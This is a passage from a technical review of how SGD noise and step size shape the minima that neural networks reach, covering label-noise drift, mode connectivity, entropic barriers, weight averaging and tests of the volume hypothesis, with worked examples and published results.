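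Damian and colleagues tested the drift on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, starting from two solutions that fit every training image. One came from full-batch training and had 76% test accuracy. The other came from a network that had first memorised random labels, and had 48%. Ordinary SGD would barely move from either, because the residuals are almost zero. When each label had a 20% chance of being flipped at each step, SGD moved away from both. From the first solution it matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and from the second it came within one percentage point. The trace and test accuracy were strongly correlated, but both changed during the same training runs, so the correlation doesn't show that the lower trace caused the improvement.

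### When the drift changes the function

In the two-weight network, the drift only rebalances weights that compute the same function, but with more weights it can change the function too. In the earlier model with u = a₁b₁ and v = a₂b₂, every solution has u + v = 1. If training starts at u = 2 and v = −1 with both pairs balanced in size, each step multiplies a₁ and b₁ by 1 − ηr, and a₂ and b₂ by 1 + ηr. The product uv therefore shrinks by the factor (1 − η²r²)² while descent keeps u + v near 1, so the coefficients approach u = 1 and v = 0. The trace falls from 6 to 2, and the output on the new input (1, 0) changes from 2 to 1.

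Li and colleagues proved a large-scale version for a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares. In this model, the flattest solution minimizes the sum of absolute coefficients, or a weighted version of that sum. If only k of d true coefficients are nonzero, label-noise SGD can start almost anywhere and recover them using about k·log d examples. Gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d.

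### Where the gradient penalty comes from

A second line of theory starts from SGD's finite steps and doesn't need special noise. Because of these steps, SGD's path differs slightly from continuous descent on the loss L. Backward error analysis is used to look for a modified loss M whose continuous descent path matches the actual steps.

For full-batch descent the calculation is short. Continuous descent on M for a time η moves the weights by

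−η∇M + ½η²∇²M∇M + smaller terms

whereas one step moves them by −η∇L. The two agree to second order in η if ∇M = ∇L + ½ηH∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², this gives the modified loss from the previous section, M = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

In minibatch training, suppose an epoch uses each minibatch once, in random order. SGD evaluates each gradient g_k after moving along the gradients of the earlier minibatches, which adds terms η²H_k g_j for every j before k. Averaged over all orders, every pair of different minibatches contributes equally, but no minibatch ever follows itself. The missing terms H_k g_k are half the gradients of ‖g_k‖², and they turn the modified loss into

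M = L + (η/4) · average of ‖g_B‖²

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives this formula for small but finite steps. The formula describes the position after one epoch, averaged over shuffles. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) follows a run of several SGD steps, with an error of order η³. It finds the same bias towards small gradients, and a second bias towards aligning later gradients with those at the start of the run.

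Geiping's team added this penalty to full-batch training, but it arises in ordinary SGD without being added. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) proves that every local minimum of a non-negative loss remains a local minimum of the full-batch modified loss, so the full-batch penalty does not move the weights away from one. With minibatches, the penalty at a point on the floor is η/4 times the variance of the minibatch gradient. In the two-weight network with single-example batches, this is (ησ²/4)(a² + b²), which agrees with the small-step result for label noise.

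The agreement doesn't extend to all noise. Damian and colleagues found that when the noise covariance isn't proportional to the Hessian, the quantity that SGD locally lowers can change from place to place. They constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. Descent on a fixed modified loss can't cycle, so the formula for M can't describe every long training run. Its derivation covers only one epoch, and small errors can accumulate over the 1/η² steps that the drift takes.

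### Low fluctuation is not the same as flatness

Huang and Deng link flat minima to SGD's "implicit bias toward low gradient variance". Xu and colleagues solved a model exactly in which low gradient variance can require a sharp minimum. The model is a deep linear network with D layers,

f(x) = W_D ⋯ W₂W₁x

which they train with squared error on labels y = Vx + ε. Here V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise with mean zero, whose covariance matrix Σ_ε records how noisy each output is. The noise can be fresh at each step or a permanent feature of labels that the network can't fit. Because of the model's matrix symmetries, the best-fitting solutions include arbitrarily sharp ones.

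They measure sharpness by the trace T of the Hessian, and fluctuation by S, the average squared length of the gradient. If the noise in different outputs is independent, with standard deviation σⱼ in output j, then at a minimum

T = Σⱼ average of ‖∇fⱼ‖², while S = Σⱼ σⱼ² · average of ‖∇fⱼ‖²

where ∇fⱼ is the gradient of output j with respect to the weights. If all outputs are equally noisy, S is a constant times T, and the least fluctuating minimum is also the flattest. With unequal noise, a network can lower S by making its noisy outputs less sensitive to the weights and its quiet outputs more sensitive, even if T rises. A network with one output has no such choice. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier theories of label noise covered only this case, which is why they always found a preference for flatness.

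Their theorem concerns the minimisers of the modified loss as η goes to zero. These are the solutions with the lowest S, and they all have the same Hessian eigenvalues. The selected sharpness therefore doesn't depend on the starting point, and it splits into two parts:

T = T_min + Δ_SGD

T_min is the lowest trace of any solution that fits the task, whatever the training method. Δ_SGD is the extra sharpness that comes from minimising fluctuation. It is zero if and only if the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs.

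#### A worked case with two outputs

Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. Hidden unit i receives input i with weight aᵢ and passes it to output i with weight bᵢ, so that aᵢbᵢ = 1. All cross-connections are zero, but they still receive gradients. Then

T = 2(a₁² + b₁²) + 2(a₂² + b₂²)

S = (σ₁² + σ₂²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(σ₁²b₁² + σ₂²b₂²)

The flattest solution has all four weights equal to 1 and a trace of 8. When the noise has standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, S is lowest near a₁ = 1.19, b₁ = 0.84, a₂ = 0.12 and b₂ = 8.4. The fluctuation there is 286, compared with 400 at the flattest solution, but the trace is 146.

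The cross-connection from hidden unit 2 to output 1 explains the result. Noise in output 1 makes the weight of that connection fluctuate in proportion to the activity of hidden unit 2, so a smaller a₂ reduces the fluctuation. The weight b₂ must then grow to keep a₂b₂ = 1. This adds little fluctuation because output 2 has little noise, but it makes output 2 very sensitive to a₂, which makes the minimum sharp.

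One can check this selection without the modified loss. If G is the minibatch gradient with respect to the product W₂W₁, each SGD step changes W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ by exactly

η²(W₁GᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀGGᵀW₂)

which is the matrix version of the rule for a² − b². When label noise dominates the residual, setting the average change to zero gives the same condition as minimising S. So the objection about cycling doesn't undermine the two-layer case.

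The formula of Xu and colleagues gives the following traces for the same copying task:

| Ratio of the two noise levels | Selected trace, two layers | Selected trace, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the flattest solution) | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 19 | 32 |
| 100 | 146 | 258 |

In general, T lies between c₁D√κ and c₂Dκ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ε, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the task. Sharpness therefore grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal. The same bounds hold for λmax under an extra alignment condition.

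In this model, sharpness rises during training if it starts below its final value and falls if it starts above, so a rise doesn't by itself show that SGD prefers sharp minima.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

Xu and colleagues first trained three-layer linear networks with two inputs and two outputs. When both noise levels were 10, the trace settled at the predicted minimum. When they were 10 and 0.1, the trace rose well above that minimum.

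They then compared equal and unequal noise in small nonlinear networks:

- A two-layer ReLU network with 4 hidden units learned to imitate one with 100, with noise levels of 3 and 0.03 in the unequal case.
- A two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units learned MNIST digits from softened labels, with ten times as much noise on five of the classes as on the other five.
- A small transformer and a recurrent network, which processes its input one element at a time, also learned from teacher networks.

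Unequal noise gave sharper solutions in all these networks, under both squared error and cross-entropy. Sharpness stopped rising at the most extreme noise ratios, which Xu and colleagues attribute to runs that were too short to reach the sharpest minima.

In these comparisons, the team made the noise unequal by lowering it in some outputs and leaving it unchanged in the others, which also reduced the total noise. This doesn't matter in the linear model, because multiplying all the noise by a constant leaves the selected minimum unchanged. But in nonlinear networks or short runs, weaker noise could itself leave the weights at a sharper point, so part of the difference may come from the amount of noise.

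Another experiment better isolates the role of minibatches. Partway through training a linear network with unequal noise, the team switched from SGD to nearly noiseless descent with a single batch of 1,000 examples, and the sharpness stopped rising. This rise in sharpness therefore differs from progressive sharpening, which also occurs in full-batch descent.

Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could explain why transformers become sharper when trained on language. Nouns and verbs are much harder to predict from context than words such as "the", so noise levels differ widely between outputs. They didn't test this explanation on a language model.

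### Limits of the small-step assumption

The theorem identifies the minima of a modified loss, but not the path SGD follows to reach them or how long it takes. It also includes only the leading effect of the step size. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that larger steps might suppress the preference for sharpness, and that their theory can't explain the edge of stability.

Their three-layer test comes close to that limit. By their formula, the selected solution has a largest eigenvalue of about 190, while the step size η = 0.01 puts the full-batch stability limit at 200. Minibatch noise lowers the limit further. If the noise were more unequal, SGD couldn't settle at the predicted minimum without a smaller step size. SGD can therefore reach an "arbitrarily sharp" solution only if η shrinks as the sharpness grows. Since the drift takes about 1/η² steps, training would become very slow.

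In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) object more generally that rigorous continuous-time approximations often require unrealistically small steps. They keep the step size fixed and let the number of weights grow. For linear networks whose coefficients are products of two weights, the loss and the trace divided by the number of inputs then both follow predictable curves, even for large steps. In some of their simulations the loss rose sharply while the trace fell, so larger steps can reduce curvature through temporary instability as well as through slow drift along the valley floor. Their proofs assume Gaussian inputs and fresh data at every step, and don't cover networks with several noisy outputs, where Xu and colleagues found the preference for sharp minima.

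## What separates basins: loss barriers, curvature and steep walls

Two networks trained from different starting points usually fit the training data equally well, but a network with the average of their weights usually does not. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured test error along the straight line between each pair's weights. The highest error was 66% for a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more units per layer), 80% for a 158-layer ResNet, and 90% for VGG-16, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

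The same team found that curved paths connect such pairs of minima despite these barriers, and that training loss and test error stay nearly constant along them. Di Carlo and colleagues point out that SGD rarely travels along these paths, so something other than high loss must keep a run near one end.

The two-weight network has the same geometry. The minima (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) lie on one curve of zero loss, but at their midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), the output is about 4.5 and the loss is 6.2.

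### Finding a low-loss path

Garipov's team looked for paths made of two straight segments:

1. Fix the two trained networks as the ends of the path, and place a bend θ at their midpoint.
2. Pick a random point on the path.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point, and use it to move θ downhill. The ends stay where they are.
4. Repeat until the updates converge.

In the two-weight network, moving the bend from the midpoint to (1, 1) lowers the highest loss on the path from 6.2 to 0.16. More bends would lower it further. In large networks, one bend was often sufficient, and it could be in more than one place. For one pair of VGG-16 networks 50 units apart, two searches started at the midpoint and ended with bends 29.6 units apart.

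The networks along a path don't all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network at least 40% of the way along. This lowered test error as much as averaging the predictions of the networks at the two ends, so the paths don't exist only because of rescaling symmetry.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with AutoNEB, a method from molecular physics. It starts with a chain of points on the straight line between two minima and moves each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain. If the points could also move along the chain, they would slide away from its highest part, which the method has to measure. AutoNEB spaces the points evenly and adds new ones wherever the loss between neighbours is too high.

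The results depended on the network and the dataset:

| Network and data | Training loss at the minima | Highest training loss on the path | Rise in test error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 2.0 |

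"Essentially no barriers" therefore means that the barriers are low compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. Along the ResNet-56 path, the loss still rises to seven times its value at the ends, a level the network passed about halfway through training. But these values are upper bounds, because AutoNEB can miss a lower path.

Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare units make the paths possible, and a small example supports this. In the two-weight network, every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where ab = 0 and the loss is ½. If we add a second hidden unit whose weights start at zero, the output becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. We can then lower a₁ and b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising a₂b₂ from 0 to 1, and continue lowering a₁ and b₁ to −1 while returning a₂ and b₂ to 0. We can keep the output at 1 throughout, so the loss is zero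 along the whole path.

In the same network, a loss barrier can lie on the straight line between two copies of one function. Swapping the hidden units turns (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 1). At the midpoint all four weights are ½, the output is ½ and the loss is 0.125.

### Sharing the start of training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked when minibatch noise stops affecting which side of a straight-line barrier a run ends up on. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random image alterations. They measured error at 30 points on the straight line between the two trained networks. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends. According to *Model Merging* (2026), measuring the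 barrier is useful in practice because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't raise the loss if no barrier separates them.

When the copies split at the very start, error on the line rose to the level of guessing in every network except a small one trained on handwritten digits. Later splits lowered the barrier. The team counted a network as stable once the barrier was below two percentage points of test error:

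| Network and data | Shared training needed for stability |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which could by itself explain the lower barriers. To check this on CIFAR-10, Frankle and colleagues gave every copy a full-length run after the split and restarted the step-size schedule. The barriers hardly changed, so the state of the network at the split explains why they were lower.

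On ImageNet, ResNet-50 became stable later when measured by training error, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split the team tried. The evidence that the basin is determined early in training is therefore clearest in the CIFAR-10 networks. This early settling resembles the freezing that Yang and colleagues detected from their networks' mistakes.

Shared training probably helps because it gives the hidden units the same roles in both copies. Independent runs can assign those roles differently, which can create a barrier even between equivalent networks, as in the swapped example.

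### How changing curvature creates a barrier

Even a path with constant loss can resist a noisy run if the valley narrows along the way. Let y be the position along a level valley floor and x the distance from it. Suppose the loss is

L(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

where g(y) is the curvature across the valley at y. Add white noise of strength T, which Di Carlo and colleagues take to be proportional to η/B to first approximation. If x settles much faster than y changes, we can average over x:

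1. At a fixed y, the noise spreads x around zero with variance T/g(y).
2. At distance x from the floor, the loss has slope ½g′(y)x² in the direction of y.
3. Averaging over x turns this slope into ½T·g′(y)/g(y), which is the derivative of ½T ln g(y).

The position y therefore moves as if the level floor had the height

V(y) = ½T ln g(y)

and the noise pushes it towards lower curvature. Di Carlo's team calls this an entropic force, because it comes from random fluctuations and disappears when T is zero. A stretch of high curvature between two flatter regions then acts as an entropic barrier.

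Their paper gives the potential as T ln g(y), twice this value, because its averaged force omits the ½ in the loss. The share of time that the weights spend at each point along the floor is proportional to the width of the low-loss region there, and so to 1/√g. This share is also proportional to e^(−V/T), so V must be the smaller value, (T/2) ln g(y).

Suppose the curvature is ten times as high in the middle of a path as at its ends. The published formula gives a barrier of T ln 10, or 2.3T, so the weights would spend about a tenth as much time in the middle as on an equal stretch near an end. The corrected formula gives a barrier of 1.15T, which raises that fraction to about a third, and neither barrier would keep the weights near one end for long.

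In a large network, however, every steep direction adds its own ½T ln g to the barrier. If 100 directions become ten times as steep, the barrier is 115T, and the time spent in the middle falls by a factor of 10^50. If 1,000 directions become only 10% steeper, the barrier is 48T. So the number of directions that sharpen can matter more than how much λmax rises.

Minibatch noise isn't white. Where it grows with curvature, as in label-noise drift, the fluctuations don't shrink as the valley narrows, so the push towards flatter regions is stronger than this formula predicts.

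### Measuring the force along a path

To test the idea, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-16-4 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and connected the trained networks with AutoNEB. Loss was often lower along the paths than at their ends, but the trace and λmax both rose sharply towards the middle. On one path, they also estimated the leading part of the spectrum from 1,024 training images, and that whole part shifted upwards. By the argument above, such a broad shift should produce a much larger barrier than a rise in λmax alone.

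The team argues that the lower loss on the path doesn't explain the higher curvature, even though sharpness often rises as training lowers the loss. The loss fell only between the first and second points of the chain and then stayed about constant, while both sharpness measures kept rising.

They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a modified SGD that moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 ordinary steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the force, which depends on displacement across the valley building up over several steps.

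With a batch size of 16 and a step size of 0.02, the networks drifted back to the nearest end of the path. Those that started farther from an end took longer. Smaller batches and larger steps both sped up the return, even after the team corrected for the longer distance that larger steps cover. Near the end of the path, the networks moved towards higher training loss, so the force from noise there was stronger than the force from the loss gradient. Adam and SGD with momentum returned faster than plain SGD.

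These results are good evidence that the force exists, but the simple formula doesn't fit them in detail. If the force is proportional to η/B, the return time should grow in proportion to the batch size, but exponential growth described the measured times well. The white-noise assumption or the repeated return to the path could explain the difference.

It is less certain that entropic barriers explain why ordinary SGD stays near one minimum. AutoNEB looks for paths with low loss, not low curvature, so a flatter path between the same networks may exist. Di Carlo's team acknowledges that its choice of paths could bias the results. SGD also left the path and wandered in other directions when the team didn't hold it there. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random walk is unlikely to reach one particular distant minimum even if nothing blocks the way.

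Straight lines between copies of a network that share early training avoid the bias of AutoNEB, but they are also a special choice of path. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the rise in loss along these lines shrank quickly as the copies shared more training, while the rise in curvature shrank more slowly. Di Carlo's team concludes that entropic forces matter relatively more late in training.

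For this comparison, they divide the highest value along the line by the lowest, separately for loss and curvature. These ratios don't measure the strengths of the corresponding forces. Doubling the loss from 0.001 to 0.002 may hardly affect a run, whereas doubling the curvature in 1,000 directions creates an entropic barrier of about 350T. The comparison does show that a line without a loss barrier can still cross a sharper region.

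### Valleys with one steep wall

A valley can also be wider on one side of a solution than on the other. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) found directions in which the loss rises much faster on one side. Along one such direction in a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, between 1.2 and 2.5 units from the solution, the slope stayed below 0.2 on the gentle side and above 1.5 on the steep side. The Hessian can't detect this asymmetry, because a quadratic approximation is the same on both sides.

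They found asymmetric directions in every ResNet and DenseNet solution they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only when they chose the directions in a particular way. Random directions were often asymmetric if all their entries were positive, but usually not if the entries had both signs. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the flat region can extend further in directions whose signs agree more closely with those of the trained weights.

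Both papers link the asymmetry to batch normalisation. He and colleagues found that directions involving only the batch-normalisation weights were more asymmetric than directions involving only the other weights, though they call this evidence preliminary. The 2024 paper adds that the starting values of the batch-normalisation weights also affect the symmetry of the valley.

He et al. argue that the best place in such a valley is on the gentler side of its lowest point. Suppose the training loss is w for positive w and −5w for negative w, so the left wall is five times as steep as the right one. Suppose also that the test loss has the same shape but is shifted one unit to the left or right, with equal probability. At w = 0, the test loss is 1 or 5, which averages 3. At w = 1, it is 2 or 0, which averages 1. Moving from w = 0 to w = 1 therefore raises the training loss by 1 but lowers the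 average test loss by 2.

Their general theorem assumes that training and test losses differ by this kind of shift. Along one direction in the ResNet-110, moving the test curve by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between the curves from 0.22 to 0.03, which supports the idea of a shift. But the theorem also requires shifts in both directions to be equally likely, and a single trained network isn't enough to establish this.

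### Why averaging moves towards the centre

SGD with a constant step size tends to stay on the gentle side for longer. In the example with slopes of 5 and 1, take η = 0.1 and start at w = −0.05. One step crosses to 0.45, and it then takes five steps to return:

−0.05, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05

The average over one cycle is 0.2, which lies on the gentle side. He et al. prove that the average also falls on this side when the steps are noisy, if the asymmetry is large enough and the noise is bounded.

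Averaging the weights that SGD visits helps in symmetric valleys too. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) explains this by modelling those weights as samples from a Gaussian centred on the minimum. With a million dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.001 in each, almost every sample lies about 1 unit from the minimum, while the average of 100 independent samples lies only about 0.1 from it. The samples are therefore near the edge of the region that SGD explores, and their average is well inside it.

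Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) usually starts after about 75% of ordinary training. It continues with a constant or repeatedly falling step size, saves the weights at regular intervals and averages them. If the network uses batch normalisation, one more pass through the data recalculates the normalisation statistics for the averaged weights.

With the same number of passes through CIFAR-100, SWA raised test accuracy from 78.5% to 79.8% for a ResNet-164 and from 72.6% to 73.9% for VGG-16. The gain was much larger for a Wide ResNet trained with a constant step size, where the individual networks stayed near 65% but averaging their weights gave 81.7%. Much of that gap comes from removing the noise of large steps. The first two comparisons are a better measure of what averaging adds, because the ordinary runs had already reduced their step size.

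On the line from the SWA solution to the ordinary SGD solution, Izmailov and colleagues found no barrier. The SGD solution lay near a steep wall, with slightly lower training loss and higher test error. He's team confirmed this by starting SGD with a small step size from SWA solutions on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Training accuracy, SWA then SGD | Test accuracy, SWA then SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 95.0%, 97.5% | 78.9%, 78.3% |
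| ResNet-164 | 97.5%, 99.1% | 80.7%, 76.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | 99.84%, 99.87% | 72.3%, 71.5% |

Training accuracy rose and test accuracy fell in all three networks, although test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in two of them. A solution that looks wider in random directions may therefore be at a different position in the same valley rather than in a different minimum.

He and colleagues extend this explanation to batch size. They trained a network with batches of 128, continued with batches of 32, and found no barrier between the two solutions. But the two solutions were likely to share a valley because the second run started where the first ended. The experiment shows that smaller batches can improve a network's position within a valley, but it doesn't show that independent runs with large and small batches reach the same valley.

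Averaging also requires the low-loss region to be nearly straight. The average of (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) has a loss of 6.2, even though a zero-loss path connects them. SWA avoids this problem because it averages points from late in a single run, when straight-line barriers have usually disappeared.

### The river valley in language-model training

The loss is usually still falling when language-model pre-training stops, which fits a valley with a sloping floor better than one with a level floor. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downwards. With large steps, the weights bounce between the sides while moving slowly downstream. Reducing the step size lets them drop to the floor.

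We can calculate how much the bouncing adds to the loss. Let x be the displacement in a steep direction with curvature h, and let the gradient noise in that direction have variance σ². Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ², so the variance of x settles at

ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

The added loss is ½h times this variance, or about ησ²/4 when ηh is small. The curvature h cancels because a steeper wall keeps the weights closer to the floor. With d steep directions, the total added loss is about dησ²/4, which agrees with the paper's result for small steps.

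This explains the schedule in the title, which raises the step size over a short initial period, holds it constant for most of training and reduces it at the end. If bouncing adds 0.1 to the loss, a tenfold smaller step eventually removes 0.09 of it. But progress downstream is also proportional to η, so covering the same distance would then take ten times as many steps. Keeping the steps large until late in training allows more progress, although the added loss hides part of it.

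The loss can therefore fall suddenly in the final phase without training having found a new basin. Averaging the weights should have a similar effect, because the average of points on opposite sides of a basin lies near its floor. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that averaging may substitute for step-size decay. It also reports that Kaddour's method, which averages the most recent saved copies of the weights, sped up training on language tasks.

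The river model assumes small steps and equally strong noise in all steep directions. It also treats motion along the valley floor as ordinary gradient descent, without an entropic force. That is reasonable where the floor's slope outweighs the effect of the valley's changing width, but where the floor is nearly level, changes in width could determine which way the weights drift.

Measurements on language models support parts of this picture. The quadratic approximation that Meterez and colleagues tested worked better with a decreasing step size, as expected if smaller steps keep the weights closer to the basin floor, where a quadratic is more accurate. But both that experiment and Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates for Pythia used single runs, so neither tests whether loss or entropic barriers separate independently trained language models.

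## Tests of whether volume determines what training finds

Loss barriers and entropic forces can keep a run near one solution, but they don't explain why the run reached that solution instead of another that fits the data equally well. The volume hypothesis attributes this to how much of weight space each kind of solution occupies. Researchers use the name for two claims. The selection claim is that training favours low-loss basins with large volume. The majority claim is that weight settings that generalise well fill most of the volume of all settings that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) test the majority claim in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They point out that *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* and the work of Scherlis and Belrose instead concern the volume of low-loss basins.

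### Why evidence for one claim may not support the other

Either claim can be true without the other, because the selection claim doesn't involve test data and the majority claim, which is about the set of solutions, doesn't involve an optimiser. Suppose there is one good basin with volume 100 and 1,000 bad basins with volume 1 each. An optimiser that picks basins in proportion to their volume is 100 times as likely to reach the good basin as any particular bad one, so the selection claim holds. But it still ends in a bad basin 91% of the time, because bad basins fill most of the volume and the majority claim is false. Conversely, good solutions could fill 99% of the volume while the optimiser always ends up in the other 1%. Volume explains why trained networks generalise only if both claims are true.

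Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences with an identity. Let A and B be two regions of weight space that both have low training loss. Then

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (mean density in A / mean density in B)

Volume means probability under the distribution of starting weights. Density is the probability that training ends near a point divided by the probability of starting near it. Before training, the density ratio between any two regions is 1. Scherlis and Belrose propose a modest form of the hypothesis, in which the volume ratio still outweighs the density ratio at the end of training.

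In the two-weight network, suppose a and b start anywhere between −4 and 4 with equal probability. The stretches of the low-loss strip from a = 1 to 2 and from a = 2 to 4 have equal area, so the volume ratio is 1. Noiseless descent, which keeps a² − b² constant, takes about 11% of starting points to minima in the first stretch and about 14% to minima in the second, so the density ratio is 1.26. If the weights start between −10 and 10 instead, the volume ratio stays at 1 but the density ratio rises to 2.1. Volume is therefore a fair guide to where descent ends in this network, but the starting distribution also matters.

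A much stronger form of the selection claim is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so that the probability of ending at weights w is proportional to their starting probability times e^(−L(w)), where L is the loss summed over the examples. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and it can fail even within a single basin. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 4 and equal starting variance, Bayesian sampling from a broad starting distribution would give about four times as much variance in the flatter direction. Gradient descent without noise, run for one unit of time, multiplies the variances by e^(−2) and e^(−8), which leaves about 400 times as much variance in the flatter direction. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer the weaker claim that the total probability of ending in each basin is proportional to its volume, however training spreads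 the weights inside it.

### Poisoned minima

A direct way to test the selection claim is to construct bad solutions that training doesn't normally find and compare their volumes with those of ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues did this with the loss

(1 − β) × (loss on the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) on a poison set)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The second average is low when the network gives correct labels little probability. The factor β is the share of each minibatch that comes from the poison set, and changing it produced minima with a range of test accuracies.

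Huang and colleagues ran SGD on the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional problem in which the classes form interleaved spirals, and switched to the poisoned loss at various points along SGD's path. They found bad minima near every point they tried, so these minima aren't confined to some distant part of weight space. The bad minima had almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for SGD itself.

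Basin volume correlated strongly with test accuracy on both the Swiss roll and the photographs of house numbers. For the house numbers, the basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. In a network with about 270,000 weights, the size of the team's CIFAR-10 network, that is a difference of only about 9% in average radius. The size of the gap is unreliable because the volumes were estimated by sampling random directions.

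Scherlis and Belrose repeated the test with their improved estimator on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with 3.4 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured the volume of the region in which its outputs stayed nearly the same. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the unpoisoned one, with or without preconditioning. The result also held when they measured volume on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

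For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its validation loss also began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison term at first slowed both learning and the usual decline in volume that comes with it, and that overfitting later reduced the volume. A smaller volume therefore isn't a reliable sign of poisoning at every stage of training.

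Poisoned minima may also be smaller because a poisoned network has to fit the poison set as well as the training set, and fitting more examples restricts the weights more, whether the extra labels are right or wrong. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports results for both kinds of extra data, with 6,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images as the base. Adding about 3% wrongly labelled images made the minima noticeably smaller, except in some CIFAR-10 runs. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images also shrank the minima, but by less. The extra constraints therefore explain part of the effect, and the wrong labels seem to explain the rest.

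These results support the selection claim, since training avoids solutions with small basins. But they don't establish the majority claim, because bad basins may vastly outnumber good ones. With ten classes, there are 9^20,000, or about 10^19,085, ways to misclassify every one of 20,000 test images. If each had its own basin, the bad basins could have more total volume than a good basin 10^10,000 times larger than any of them.

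### Guess-and-check

Random sampling tests the majority claim without measuring any basins. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure called guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. The procedure uses no gradients, so each accepted network is a fair sample from the volume of weights that fit the data. The average test accuracy of many such networks shows how well a typical fitting solution generalises.

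The method works only for tiny training sets. If a network's labels were independent coin flips, it would fit n two-class examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and 10,000 test examples. They chose LeNet, a small convolutional classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. LeNet had enough weights to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test examples wrong, yet the randomly drawn networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

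That comparison depended on grouping the networks by loss. If a ReLU network already classifies everything correctly, scaling up its weights can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing any label. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights of each layer before computing the loss, and compared only networks with similar normalised losses. They acknowledged in slides for a talk that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher normalised loss. This is a serious limitation because, if SGD generalises better by reaching solutions with lower normalised loss, comparing networks at similar loss removes the advantage that the experiment should measure.

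Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also objected to the starting weights, which lie between −1 and 1 and make the network's outputs large. Once SGD has classified every training image correctly, large outputs mean the loss and its gradient are already tiny. For two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the right output minus the wrong one. Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 at m = 1 but only 0.000000002 at m = 20. SGD therefore in effect stops as soon as it fits the data, leaving the images close to the boundary between the classes.

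Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 LeNets by each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |

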